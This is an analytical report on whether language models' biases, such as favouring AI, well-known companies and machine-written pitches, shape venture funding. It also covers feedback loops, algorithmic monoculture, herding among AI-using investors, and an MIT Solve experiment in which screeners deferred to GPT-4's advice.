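Some investors seem better suited to novel startups. *Human Capital Breadth and the Financing of Innovative Startups* (Duevski) finds that venture partners with broader backgrounds are more likely to lead investments in untried business models, and that they increase these companies' chances of major success. The same partners do worse with familiar businesses. This suggests that a novel startup can't expect equally good help from every investor. It also gives partners with broad backgrounds a reason to specialise in the companies that algorithms handle badly.

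A small investor may fund a technology at the start, but many technologies need far more money later. The battery company in the first example needed $10 million for a factory. If the large firms that supply later rounds rely on systems that favour familiar businesses, an early investor may decide not to invest, for fear that nobody will pay for the factory. This would be a greater problem for batteries and reactors than for software, which a company can often sell without building anything physical.

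Crumling found that other investors follow data-driven firms into regions with little venture capital. After a data-driven firm made its first investment in such a region, later venture activity there rose by roughly 10% to 30%, and local companies produced more patents. Other investors might also follow these firms toward familiar businesses, which would add to the tilt instead of offsetting it. No study appears to have checked whether anyone else funded the novel startups that data-driven firms turned down.

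Founders may respond too. Mazet Sonilhac asks whether they will start more businesses that resemble earlier ones if those are easier to fund. Some would only need to reword their descriptions to make their startups look more familiar, without changing the technology. Others might give up on an unusual idea before showing it to any investor, and tracing rejected startups would not reveal how many had done so.

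## Do language models favour AI, and does that explain the AI funding boom?

AI companies now receive most of the world's venture capital, and many investors use language models to help assess startups. If those models favour AI, they may be steering money toward the technology they are built on. Researchers have found fairly good evidence that language models favour AI in at least some kinds of advice, but the evidence that this preference caused the funding boom is much weaker.

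### Asking for the top five

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models for advice on investments, startups, careers and subjects to study. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok released in 2026. Each model was asked 20 questions in five wordings each, for a total of 100. It answered each one with five recommendations, ranked from strongest to weakest. A typical question was "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" None of the questions mentioned AI, and the models could not search the web.

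AI appeared in 75% of the lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.2, so the models usually put it first. Nearly every list of startups or study subjects included AI, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

The investment figure is lower partly because AI was an unlikely answer to some of the questions. One was about the best asset classes, and the usual answers are shares, bonds and property. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, tested 17 models and reported stronger results for the proprietary ones, whose developers do not release them for others to run. AI appeared in all of these models' answers about startup sectors, and ranked first. It appeared in 70% of their answers about investment sectors.

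The startup result may overstate how strongly the models favour AI. The researchers counted any recommendation that contained a term such as "AI" or "machine learning", so "AI bookkeeping for dentists" would count as AI, though an investor might call it accounting software. The questions also all asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. An investor who asked which technologies other investors were neglecting would probably get a different list.

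### When does a preference count as a bias?

Trabelsi and colleagues call this first result prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists. In early 2026 AI was a reasonable answer to a question about the top startup sectors, since most of the money had gone to it the year before. An answer that left it out would have seemed badly informed.

Whether AI was also the best investment is a separate question, because an important technology can be a bad investment if investors have already bid its price too high. Someone who asked for the most promising sector in 1999 would probably have been told it was the internet. That was right about the technology, but people who bought internet shares that year mostly lost money. The word "top" in a prompt doesn't specify whether a model should judge importance or investment value.

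To test whether models overrate AI, the researchers asked each model to estimate yearly salaries that they could check against records. They used 2,004 American job records from applications to employ foreign workers. Half were for AI jobs, which the researchers matched with the other jobs by year, occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11% and the other salaries by 3.5%.

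In a further test, the researchers changed only the job title. Replacing an ordinary title with an AI one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%, so a prediction of $120,000 would become about $132,000. The recorded salaries for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher.

The salary records behind this apparent evidence of bias have an important weakness. They give the "prevailing wage", the typical pay for an occupation, place and skill level, which employers must at least match. This figure usually comes from tables that don't separate AI jobs from others in the same occupation. Because the researchers matched jobs on occupation, state and pay level, the recorded wages for AI and non-AI jobs were bound to be close. If companies actually pay machine learning engineers more than other software developers, a model that estimated their pay accurately would look biased.

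The third experiment avoids this problem by using actual counts. The models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications American college programmes had awarded in a given year. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were about 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. Some of this gap is probably because AI programmes are new, and about a third of all the programmes in the test had no graduates that year. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the gap fell to about 15%, which was only just statistically significant. All 11 models erred in the same direction in both the salary and degree experiments, but this is weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be, because the models share much of their training data.

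The January version also compared openly released models' internal representations of 14 academic fields with phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". AI was the closest match on average, but it was also the closest match to phrases such as "the most useless course of study". This suggests that AI is prominent in these models' representations in both good and bad contexts, not that the models rate it favourably.

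Language models probably do overrate AI somewhat. What this means for startups is less clear, because estimating a salary is a different task from judging a company. To find out, a researcher could adapt the title experiment by giving a model the same pitch twice, with the product described once as AI and once as ordinary software, and comparing the scores.

Even a small preference could matter when an investor reads only the top of a list. Suppose 1,000 startups apply to a firm, and a third of them are AI companies that are no better or worse than the rest. A model scores each application, and about two thirds of the scores fall within ten points of the average. If staff read the 50 highest-scoring applications, about 17 should be from AI companies. If the model adds three points to every AI company's score, that number rises to about 24.

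### Apple, Microsoft and polished pitches

Models also favour particular companies. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 16,200 requests for investment advice, which varied details such as the budget, the length of the investment and the investor's attitude to risk. Each model received each request five times, for a total of 567,000 samples. Every model put Microsoft among its three largest stock investments, and six of the seven put Apple in their top two. Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of all its stock investments into Apple.

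The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product gets the same amount and close to 1 when a few get nearly everything. The average for stocks was 0.95. Companies differ enormously in size, so an investor who bought the whole stock market in proportion to each company's value would also have a high score. But size doesn't fully explain the preference for Apple, which made up only about 7% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in early 2025.

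Telling the models to be fair or to think step by step lowered the Gini index by only 0.02 on average, though it helped more in some cases. Asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to treat every group fairly lowered its index by 0.17. All seven models are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that the models favour companies that appear often in their training text. Researchers at Rice, Michigan State and Berkeley similarly reported in 2026 that the portfolios language models choose tend to follow media attention. This could also explain the preference for AI, which people write about constantly. In that case, a model's favourites could become harder to displace if more investment brought them more coverage.

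None of this shows that models direct money to new technology, because Apple receives nothing when investors trade its existing shares. A preference for well-known companies would matter more in venture capital, but most startups are too obscure to appear much in a model's training data, so the model might favour a well-known field instead.

Language models may also favour text written by other language models. Walter Laurito and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025) by asking models to choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. The comparison with people matters because the machine-written descriptions might simply be better.

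This gives founders a reason to write their pitches with AI. If the three engineers with the battery design write their own pitch and their competitors use AI, a model that screens the applications may rank the engineers lower for reasons unrelated to the battery. This disadvantage would disappear if every founder used AI. It would affect the direction of technology only if founders in some fields used AI more than founders in others. AI founders probably use it more, which would add to any advantage they get from the subject of their pitches.

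### How large is the boom?

AI companies received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from 30% in 2022, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. In the United States, AI accounted for 65.4% of venture deal value in 2025, according to the American venture industry's trade association (NVCA, 2026).

AI's share has grown further in the United States in 2026. A widely quoted figure of 82.7% comes from the PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor, a quarterly report on American venture capital. The figure is accurate, but it covers January to September, not the third quarter alone, according to NVCA's (2026) summary of the report. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), a news story about the previous edition, reports 86% for the first half of the year. Together, these figures imply that AI's share in the third quarter was roughly 70%.

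AI companies received 64% of venture funding worldwide in the third quarter, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That share was lower than in the two previous quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

| Place and period | AI companies ($ billion) | All companies ($ billion) | AI's share |
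|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 258.7 | 427.1 | 61% |
| United States, 2025 | about 209 | 320 | 65.4% |
| United States, January–June 2026 | 355.9 | 412.7 | 86% |
| United States, January–September 2026 | about 427 | 515.8 | 82.7% |
| World, July–September 2026 | 102 | 159 | 64% |

These figures are not fully comparable because the data companies count different deals. For the third quarter of 2026, the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture investment worldwide, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), while Crunchbase counted $159 billion.

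The definition of an AI company is also unclear. The OECD identifies AI companies partly by keywords in their business descriptions. If the battery engineers wrote that they used machine learning to choose their materials, their company might count. Some of the growth could therefore come from founders who changed their descriptions but not their products. Founders have reason to do this if they believe that investors, or the models investors use, favour AI.

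The increase in AI's share up to 2025 is also partly due to a fall in other investment. AI companies raised $257.3 billion in 2021, almost exactly as much as in 2025, while total venture investment fell by about 47% from more than $800 billion. The large increase in dollars invested in AI came in 2026.

### Could language models have caused it?

The timing counts against the idea that language models caused the boom. Yearly venture investment in AI companies grew about thirtyfold between 2012 and 2021, before investors could ask ChatGPT for advice. It then fell by more than half by 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. Investment and the use of language models have both risen quickly since then, but so have the abilities of AI products and the number of people who pay for them.

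The size of the deals is a bigger problem. According to the OECD, rounds of more than $100 million made up about 73% of AI investment in 2025, and the five largest came to almost $63 billion. In the first half of 2026, rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of all American venture money (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026) attributes that half-year's record to OpenAI's $122 billion round and Anthropic's round.

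Identifiable people negotiated these deals. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, personally championed its decision to lead a $40 billion round for OpenAI in 2025. He did not need a language model to find OpenAI or rank it first. Staff at a large investor may well use a model to draft a memo or check a contract, but there's no sign that a model's bias towards AI decided any of these rounds.

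The OECD's figures make it possible to estimate how much language models could have increased AI funding through smaller deals. AI companies raised about $70 billion in 2025 in rounds of $100 million or less. Suppose language models caused half of that, and the money would otherwise have gone to companies in other fields. Without the models, AI's share of venture capital would have been 52% instead of 61%. Even if the models had caused all the smaller rounds, the share without them would have been 44%, still well above the 30% of 2022.

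Both assumptions greatly overstate the models' influence, since people still made the investment decisions at almost all of the firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied.

The largest deals do not explain all of AI's popularity, though, because investors also funded hundreds of smaller AI companies. In the first quarter of 2026, five American companies received $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook (2026). Without those deals, AI's share for the first nine months of the year falls from 82.7% to about 72%, assuming all five are AI companies.

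A model's preference could have more effect on early-stage deals. Investors are most likely to use a model to screen startups at that stage, when there are many candidates and little is known about them. About three quarters of AI deals in 2025 were early-stage, and half were for $5 million or less. AI companies made up nearly a third of all venture deals worldwide that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (January 2026). A preference like the one in the 1,000-startup example could have raised that proportion while barely changing the total amount invested.

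Small early deals can also lead to large ones. International Business Times reports that half of the money invested in the third quarter of 2026 went to companies founded since 2022. Many of these companies therefore raised their first money when investors already had language models. But the companies that raised the most were rarely unknown. One of the quarter's two largest rounds, at $5 billion, went to Safe Superintelligence. Investors would have known of its co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, without any software because he had been OpenAI's chief scientist.

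A better test would compare venture firms that started using language models to screen startups with similar firms that did not, as Bonelli and Crumling did for older data systems. If the models' bias toward AI affects funding, the firms that use them should have moved further toward AI in their small early deals. The test would also have to account for investors' enthusiasm for AI, which makes them more likely both to use it and to fund it.

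The AI funding boom may have influenced language models more than they influenced it. Journalists, investors and founders wrote a great deal about AI as investment surged, and language models learned from that text. In that case, the models' recommendations would match investors' views because the same enthusiasm had shaped both, and a model's recommendation would not be an independent reason to invest.

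### Returns, computing costs and chip makers

Investors had ordinary reasons to put money into AI. By October 2025, AI companies had produced 40% of that year's exit value (the total value of companies that investors sold or listed on a stock market), according to Fortune's *In 2025 so far, 40% of VC exit value stems from AI* (2025). These AI companies included CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Kyle Stanford's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* for PitchBook points to how quickly companies can develop AI products and how much large corporations want them. A few enormous successes produce most of the profit in venture capital, so even a modest chance of owning part of the next one can justify a high price.

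Much of that profit is still only on paper. NVCA reports that 18 American venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 private companies valued at $1 billion or more had a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion. If those valuations turn out to be too high, investors will have been wrong about their returns, but the returns they expected will still explain why they invested.

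The cost of computing explains much of the difference between AI's share of deals and its share of money. In 2025, AI companies in computing infrastructure and hosting raised $109.3 billion, or 42% of all venture investment in AI. A company that trains large AI models can spend $5 billion on chips and electricity, far more than a company that makes booking software for dentists could sensibly spend. AI would therefore receive a large share of the money even if investors didn't prefer it to other fields.

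According to SiliconANGLE, PitchBook also argues that AI has made software cheaper to build, because founders can use AI coding tools and build on existing models. This should produce more small AI startups that each need less money. That fits the deals, in which a few companies raise billions for computing and many raise a few million for products that run on it.

Chip and cloud companies have another reason to invest, because AI companies are also their customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker gets most of its money back as sales and owns part of the developer. An ordinary venture fund sells nothing to the companies it backs, so it would need to expect a much better return from the shares alone.

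Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reports that the chip maker Nvidia put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026. It also describes cloud companies that combine their investments with long-term contracts for their services. It reports that corporate investors accounted for 87.9% of the value of American venture deals in AI. That figure probably counts the full value of every round that included a corporate investor, which would overstate how much of the money came from corporations.

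The remaining venture money is also concentrated. According to NVCA, funds of $500 million or more were only 6% of the American venture funds that raised money in the first nine months of 2026, but they raised 78.1% of the total. Their partners can shift a large part of the market by changing their minds about AI, whether or not a model advises them.

Venture capital is also only part of the money behind AI. Companies such as Google and Microsoft pay for much of their AI research and many of their data centres from their own budgets, which the OECD's venture figures exclude. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment by companies and governments in the European Union alone could have reached €294 billion in 2023, more than twice the venture capital that AI companies raised worldwide that year. A startup-screening model does not influence such spending.

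### OpenAI as an investor

AI developers also choose startups to fund. OpenAI announced the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 with $100 million from Microsoft and other partners. It planned to back a few young companies in fields where it thought AI could do the most good, such as health care, climate change and education. The fund later invested in companies including Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and 1X, which makes humanoid robots.

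The fund gives OpenAI influence over which technologies get built, but human staff manage it and choose the companies. They would have a reason to favour startups that use AI even if OpenAI's models did not favour them, because those startups may become customers and show what the models can do.

The fund's original $100 million was less than 0.1% of what AI companies raised in 2025. OpenAI also offered the startups early access to its new systems, which an ordinary investor could not offer. A startup that accepts this help is likely to design its product around OpenAI's models, and may find it expensive to switch to a competitor's later.

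## Can machine choices about funding reinforce themselves?

A model that helps decide which startups get money can create a feedback loop, in which its choices change the data or conditions that shape later choices. If it favours one kind of startup, more companies of that kind will receive money, hire people and raise further rounds, and the next version of the model may learn from those results to favour the same kind. Researchers have measured several separate links in such loops, but nobody seems to have traced a complete loop in venture capital.

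### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic theory. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

When data change, model builders usually retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues write this as:

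θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), for cases Z from D(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the current model's weights, and D(θₜ) is the data that result when people act on that model's output. Z is one case in the data, such as a startup and what became of it, and ℓ is the size of the model's error on that case. Retraining picks the weights with the smallest average error on data the old model helped create.

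Retraining may eventually reach a stable point, where it produces the same weights again. Suppose that, without any model, 70% of software startups and 30% of hardware startups would raise another round. Investors then start following a model. Each point a startup scores above 50% raises its real chance by a fifth of a point, and each point below lowers it by the same amount. The first model gives software startups 70%, which raises their real chance to 74%. The next model gives them 74%, which raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, with hardware at 25%. The model's predictions are now exactly right for both groups, but ten points of the 50-point gap between them exist because investors followed the models.

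A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point never contradict the model. Another model might still do better, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only stable point has a larger error than any other model.

A small error wouldn't mean that the money was well spent, either. In the startup example, the model with the smallest error would score software startups at about 83%. That score exaggerates their chances, but it also pushes the two groups further apart, which makes their outcomes easier to predict regardless of which startups make better products.

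Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the data respond too strongly, the model can swing back and forth. For example, each field that the model rated highly could become so crowded that its startups failed, then recover once the model rated it poorly.

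### How a small lead grows or shrinks

Suppose two equally good fields start with 55% and 45% of the money. The first field's odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are 0.20. An even split has log-odds of zero. In each funding round, investors' response to the previous split multiplies the log-odds by a constant.

| Constant | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
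|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 55% | 57.5% | 61.1% | 66.3% | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 51.2% | 50.8% |

The table shows the first field's share of the money. A chance lead grows into dominance if the constant is above 1, and almost disappears if it is below 1. Nobody seems to have estimated this constant for a real funding market, so we don't know which row is most realistic.

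Even when the constant is below 1, the loop can amplify bias. Suppose the constant is 0.7, but the models also have a slight bias toward the first field, which adds 0.1 to the log-odds each round. On its own, that bias would raise the first field's share from 50% to 52.5%. Because part of each round's tilt carries over into the next, the share instead settles at about 58%, more than tripling the effect of the bias.

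### Later funding as a measure of success

The simplest feedback loop needs only one investor and one database. A model ranks a booking software company above the three engineers with the battery design. The software company gets $2 million, hires salespeople and raises another round, while the battery company runs out of money. The database now contains one more software success and one more battery failure, and the next model is trained on both.

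Howell's study of energy grants is good evidence that early funding leads to later funding. Model builders often count later funding as success, as in *PHBench* and one of Bissoto's tests. They do this partly for practical reasons, since valuations were available for only about 4% of Bissoto's funding rounds. Where valuations were known, their correlation with the money raised was about 0.77. Fundraising is therefore a reasonable guide to what investors will pay, but valuations, like funding decisions, reflect investors' opinions.

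Another problem is that funders lack outcome data for the startups they reject. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted candidates can end up arbitrarily far from the stable point that full data would give, even when its predictions don't affect outcomes. For example, if a firm's records begin with three failed battery companies and its model then rejects every other battery company, the firm will never record a fourth case that might correct the model.

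No one knows whether investors' models drift in this way. To find out, a firm would have to keep every version of its model, keep its scores for rejected startups, and fund a few low-scoring startups at random. It could then compare a model trained on later fundraising with one trained on revenue. Tax records like those Lyonnet and Stern used would show the revenue of companies that nobody funded.

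### Many investors, one ranking

A startup that one investor rejects can usually get an independent assessment from another, but not if both use the same model. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, a situation called monoculture, they make the same errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even when the shared model is more accurate than the people it replaces.

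In the model, two firms choose one candidate each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's staff, or a shared algorithm. Under two conditions, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt whatever the other did, although both would be better off if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either is better on average than its second choice. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

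An invented example shows how this can happen. One of three startups will be a great success and the other two will fail. A firm's staff rank the successful one first 50% of the time, second 20% and last 30%. The algorithm ranks it first 60% of the time, second 15% and last 25%.

| What the two firms use | Each firm's chance of backing the great startup | Chance that either firm backs it |
|---|---|---|
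| Both use their staff | 40% | 80% |
| One uses the algorithm | 47% with the algorithm, 37% with staff | 84% |
| Both use the algorithm | 37.5% | 75% |

If the first firm's staff make a mistake, the second firm's staff look at the remaining startups afresh and may catch it. If both firms use the algorithm, the second takes the next name on the same list. Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm, because it raises the firm's chance from 40% to 47% if the other uses staff, and from 37% to 37.5% if the other uses the algorithm. But when both use it, each firm's chance is 37.5%, down from 40% when both used staff.

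The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's calculations with three candidates, it was about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average value of a pick fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some patterns of error, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk there.

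These results concern the average quality of the picks. The companies that every investor leaves out may matter more for the direction of technology. If all investors reject companies developing untried battery designs, those companies fail for lack of money, and every investor's database records the failures. The next models, trained on those records, will be even less likely to recommend similar companies.

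### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that using models from different companies does less to prevent monoculture than investors might hope. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

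Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good human recruiters would also have agreed about many of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that how much monoculture a researcher finds depends on what counts as independent judgement and on which models and questions the test includes.

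Forecasting tests give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and were no more accurate as a group than a single agent.

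*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven models on 64 invented market scenarios and looked at the part of their trading that did not correct wrong prices. This part was more similar among more capable models. Averaging any number of such models would still leave about half of one model's variance.

The most extreme figure comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.03 independent advisers. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because Zhang counted only "buy" and "sell" as calls and left out recommendations to hold. Models that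 all recommend buying are also bound to be right or wrong together, which raises the correlation between their errors.

### Herding among investors who use AI

Similar advice matters only if investors act on it. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. During outages, trading by small investors fell by 5.6%, and stocks moved together less. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11% of price movements, compared with 17% at normal times. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to recover after small investors sold together, which suggests that the selling was an overreaction. This is fairly good evidence that a shared adviser makes trading more alike, but the study had no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT or which investors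 used it.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages and finds that prices adjusted to information more slowly during them, so ChatGPT seems to have helped in that respect. Its theoretical model could explain both results. In that model, as more investors adopt AI advice, prices first become more accurate because investors are better informed, then less accurate because their errors coincide.

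AI agents that trade on their own can herd. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,544 of 3,454 agents trading with real money bought the same cryptocurrency token within one hour. Over three weeks, the average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 30% to 47%. But all the agents ran on the same model and had only 12 tokens to choose from, so some overlap was inevitable.

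The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), however, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also notes that none of the studies it reviewed had applied a standard measure of herding to live trading by AI agents. AI's effect may depend on how people use it. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was associated with more informative trading on the investor website Seeking Alpha, but with emotional, contagious posts on the forum WallStreetBets.

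None of these studies covers venture capital, where a shared error could do more harm because a startup may have only a few dozen plausible investors. To test this directly, researchers could give the same thousand applications to many venture firms' systems and to their staff. If the systems unanimously rejected many more companies than the staff did, and some of those companies later did well, that would be strong evidence of harmful monoculture.

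### When founders adapt

Founders can respond to a model by changing their pitch or their company. Perdomo and colleagues simulate the first kind of response among loan applicants, who alter details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score without changing their real chance of default.

Changing a pitch to suit a model tends to stop working. If a model favors the phrase "recurring revenue", founders will add it to their pitches, weak companies will use it as often as strong ones, and retraining will reduce its weight. Changing the company is more serious. Suppose the three engineers give up on their battery and write software for managing other companies' batteries because they expect a model to rate it higher. If the software sells, retraining on that real success will strengthen the preference for software, and no one's records will include the battery.

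It's well established that wording affects language models. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents from three model families. Adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to identical facts changed which families traded and made all of them trade less. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that models also copy analysts' ratings when the prompt includes them. Naming a famous investor in a pitch might influence models in a similar way, as it presumably already influences people.

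No study seems to have measured whether founders adapt to investors' models, or how many change their product and not just their pitch. Grant agencies and accelerators could find out by comparing archived applications from before and after they announced that a model would screen applicants, including successive applications from the same founders. If the descriptions became more alike but the products did not, the effect on technology would be small.

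### AI that recommends AI

Investors put money into AI developers, which use it to build better models. More investors then use those models as advisers, and if the models favour AI, their advice brings in still more money.

The early steps of the loop are the best supported. Developers spend much of the money they raise on computing power to train models, and most of the fund managers in Carta's ledgers already pay for those models. The evidence for the last step is weak, because it is better established that the models favour AI than that this affects investment. Models that were better at recognising overpriced AI companies could even break the loop.

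Part of this loop would exist without any advice from machines, because a better product earns more revenue and attracts more investment, as happened with cars and telephones. Machines would be steering the money only to the extent that investors put more into AI because of a model's recommendation.

The log-odds example also counts against this loop as the main cause of the boom. Multiplying log-odds by a positive constant can enlarge a lead but can't turn a minority into a majority. AI went from under a third of venture capital to well over half, so something else must have pushed it past 50%, unless AI's natural share is far below that. The loop could still prolong the boom. Martin (2026) argues in *Every investment portfolio looks like the same trade* that investors' portfolios now depend alarmingly on the bet on AI.

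To test the last step, researchers could measure how many extra points each new release of a model gives a pitch for being about AI. If that number shrank from release to release, improvements in the models would be weakening the loop. To see whether investments changed too, researchers would also need to know when each venture firm switched models.

### What breaks the loops

A profitable signal usually becomes less profitable as more people use it. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested a strategy of buying stocks when ChatGPT rated their news headlines good and selling them when it rated them bad. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' growing use of language models is partly responsible, but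 this can't explain the whole fall, because much of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022.

The same thing may be happening to startups, since Bissoto found that they have become slightly less predictable. If every investor's model ranks the same company highly, its founders can demand a higher price, which reduces the investors' profit. This discourages investors from following their models, but only once they notice that their returns have fallen.

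Rivals can also profit from neglected companies. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, considers whether herding by small investors who use AI could create such opportunities for professional fund managers. Suppose the algorithm in the three-startup example put the great one first 59% of the time instead of 60%, and last 26% of the time. A firm whose rival used the algorithm would then do slightly better with its own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan find more generally that when an algorithm is only a little better than people, one firm may use it while the other does not, though this protection weakens as algorithms improve.

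Venture capital makes it hard to bet against a fashion. An investor who thinks a listed company is overpriced can borrow its shares and sell them, which pushes the price down, then buy them back later for less. Nobody can easily do this with a private startup, so a sceptical investor can only fund something else, and may wait years for other investors to agree.

Failure is the most reliable correction, because startups that don't find customers eventually close, even if investors favour them. A model trained on revenue or survival will learn from that. A model trained on later fundraising will learn more slowly, since a weak company can raise several funding rounds before it fails. Real outcomes take seven to ten years, so a firm that retrained its model every year would do so at least seven times before the first outcomes arrived. With a constant of 1.5, five rounds of retraining were enough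 to turn a 55% share into 82%.

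## When a person approves a machine's shortlist, who has decided?

At nearly every firm and agency that uses these models, a person still gives the final approval. That person may have weighed the proposals independently or added very little to the model's selection. Some of the best evidence comes from MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds and supports social ventures. Solve helped test how a language model's advice affected the people who screen its applications, then let a similar tool reject some applications outright.

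### Screening with GPT-4's advice

In spring 2024, Solve received 531 applications to its Global Health Equity Challenge, a contest for technology that widens access to health care. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues picked 48 of these applications at random for an experiment with 228 screeners. The 72 experts were Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, so they knew its standards but weren't necessarily experts in health. The 156 community screeners were students and recent graduates.

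Each screener had to pass or fail applications on five criteria. Three were mostly factual: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge, and depended on technology. The other two required judgement: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application.

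The researchers randomly assigned screeners to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, and the recommendation with written reasons. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total. The table shows how often they passed an application.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Applications | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
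| Fail on a factual criterion | 11 | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 17 | 76% | 56% | 45% |
| All | 48 | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Averaged over both kinds of advice, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application when they had AI advice. GPT-4's influence was clearest on the 17 applications it failed on a matter of judgement. Without AI, screeners passed these almost as often as the ones GPT-4 recommended. When they could read GPT-4's reasons, they passed fewer than half. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, perhaps because a screener can check the application for a prototype but has little to check a judgement of quality against.

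Experts were almost as easy to influence as community screeners. When GPT-4 gave written reasons, the experts' overall pass rate fell by about 12 points and the community screeners' by about 11. The groups clearly differed only when GPT-4 recommended a pass and gave its reasons, which raised the community screeners' pass rate by about 16 points and the experts' by a statistically insignificant 3. Wagh and Hanna report in *The Future of Grant-Making*, Solve's own account of the research, that experienced reviewers used the AI more selectively, but the published results don't really support this apart from that one case. Neotec's experienced staff did resist advice from AI, but they had committed to a score before they saw it.

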